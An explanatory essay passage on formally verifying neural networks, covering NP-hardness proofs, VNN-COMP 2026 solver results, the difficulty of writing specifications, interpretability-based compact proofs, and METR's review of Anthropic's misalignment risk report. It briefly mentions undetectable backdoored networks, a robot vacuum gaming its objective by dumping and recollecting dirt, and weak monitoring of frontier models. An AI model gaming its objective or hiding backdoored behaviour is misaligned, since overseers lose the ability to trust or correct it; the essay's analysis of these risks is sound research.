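Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found mistakes in the proof. A network's inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues had added units that were meant to exclude any input not close to 0 or 1. They computed

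max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. But x = 2ε gives 0, which passes, and so does every other x between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange instead required that

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½

which is true only if x is exactly 0 or 1. They also repaired the argument that solutions are quick to check. The original proof used the input as the solution, without showing that one could always write it down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the list of units that are on, and left the input to linear programming. Katz and colleagues later corrected the first mistake in a different way.

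Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It remains hard even if the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many ordinary weighted sums the network contains. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs switching on or off rather than from depth or complicated weights.

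These results concern the worst case, and a network trained by gradient descent may be much easier to check than one that encodes a puzzle. The ACAS Xu networks were easier, since Reluplex had to split on only a fraction of their units. But nobody can tell from a network's size whether a proof will take seconds or too long to be practical. No efficient solver could find the hidden faults that Goldwasser and colleagues described, for example, if their assumptions hold.

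### Solvers in 2026

The best current solvers avoid many splits by drawing a straight line above each undecided unit. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the two-unit network, both totals lie between −1 and 1, so the units output at most (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1, because x cancels out. This proves the requirement without splitting, whereas adding the separate limits gave 2. For larger networks the lines are often too loose. The solver then splits a unit into its on and off cases, calculates tighter lines for each, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. Graphics cards can process many cases at once.

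Researchers have compared such solvers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems. Solvers now get 116 seconds for each, whereas some of the originals took days or never finished.

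The largest network was a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as AlexNet. Its size makes the solvers sound more powerful than they are, because some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Another network had up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs, and many of its weights were zero. The vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of current models, had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

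The people who proposed the problems chose ones that were neither too easy nor hopeless, and often removed those that a simple method could solve. The winner's success rate of 94% therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary questions that a solver can answer.

One set of problems gives a better idea of how much accuracy currently has to be given up for a guarantee. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image networks with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove. One of them classified 57.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 35.5% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value would alter it. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under attacks of the same size, but only the 35.5% is guaranteed.

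Solvers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. It is easy to detect a false claim that a network violates a property by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a false proof is harder to detect. In the long term, the organisers want solvers to produce proofs that another program can check.

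Even VGG-16 is small by current standards. Cao and colleagues split a single weight matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a language model with almost 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and the leading companies' models are larger still.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

A faster solver would not help prove a requirement that nobody can state precisely. A car's vision system should detect every pedestrian, but a proof would need an exact definition of which grids of pixel values show one. Engineers have no such definition, and if they did, they could use it in place of the network. They have only photographs that people have labelled, and the labels define the right answer only for those photographs.

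Katz and colleagues described finding a specification as a key challenge and suggested robustness as a requirement that makes sense for any network. A network N is robust at an input x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest change allowed. This is exact, and a solver can check it. But a network that labels every image "pedestrian" meets it perfectly. The requirement is also wrong near a real boundary between two classes, where a small change should alter the answer, so someone has to choose a suitable δ for each input. And a proof for a thousand photographs doesn't cover the next one.

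To get closer to what they care about, researchers included a set of problems in VNN-COMP that defines the allowed images as those a second network generates when it distorts a handwritten digit. This is more realistic than changing each pixel separately, but it makes the requirement depend on the weights of another network that nobody has interpreted.

The other set includes a classifier that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. No formula covers every way of asking, so the researchers collected examples and generated rewordings of each. A language model converted each sentence into numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the versions of a question. A solver can then prove that the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model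 that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.

Ordinary software has this problem too. Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner must collect as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it can meet the requirement by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. A proof that it collects the maximum would be correct but useless. Nobody can prove that a specification is right, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check it against.

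The requirements for ACAS Xu were unusually easy to write, but one of them still turned out to be wrong. This requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The solver was useful for exposing the faulty requirement, but it couldn't determine the correct one.

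A guarantee about behaviour in the world also depends on assumptions about the world. Russell and colleagues express such a guarantee as a conditional statement that the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if the environment meets certain conditions. A car maker could avoid defining "pedestrian" by requiring that the car never come within a metre of any object. But the proof would then need a description of how other people drive and what cameras record in fog, and it would not apply wherever that description was wrong.

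### Shorter proofs through understanding

If opacity makes proofs longer, understanding a network should make them shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

If each list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on every list would prove exactly how accurate it is, but this soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Suppose someone has studied the weights and found that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Much of the proof can then deal with pairs of numbers instead of whole lists. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, a program uses the weights to check that the larger number gets more attention and to calculate the margin.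 It then has to show that these margins are large enough for the copying step to give the right answer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low minimum rather than a false one. This makes the method a strict test of whether an explanation is right, whereas people can persuade themselves that a picture of a unit makes sense.

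Gross and colleagues wrote proofs based on different amounts of understanding of the network. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better bounds. They call this evidence preliminary, and they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. The program has to treat them all as pushing the answer in the wrong direction, although in practice most of them would probably cancel. The gap between the guarantee and the network's real performance grows with each further step of the computation. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case guarantees and accept estimates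 of what typically happens. Such estimates would be less useful against an attacker, who looks for unusual cases.

In a follow-up from the same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out which single reordering of five objects has the same effect as two reorderings done in turn. Their explanation let them prove, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate. Explanations from earlier papers had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

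These networks are small enough that running them on every input is still feasible. The guarantees cover average accuracy, so a network guaranteed to be 95% accurate could still fail on any particular input. The studies support the idea that not understanding a network makes proofs about it longer, but they don't show whether anyone could understand a large network well enough to shorten a proof about it. Parameter decomposition might one day split a network into parts that such a proof could use, but so far the parts only roughly reproduce a language model's predictions, and a proof would have to account for the difference.

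### What replaces proof for the most capable models

Nobody has proved that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, will behave as its developers intend. These models are far too large for current solvers, and nobody could write down the intended behaviour as a formal requirement. Developers instead rely on tests, monitoring, and judgements about how much harm a model could cause.

Anthropic made a case of this kind in a risk report, which concluded that as of July 2026 there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet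 capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also questioned whether the assessment's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

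If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough harm, developers will need a new argument when the models become more capable. A proof about a fixed set of weights would remain valid, but only for those weights, so developers would need a new proof each time they trained the model further.
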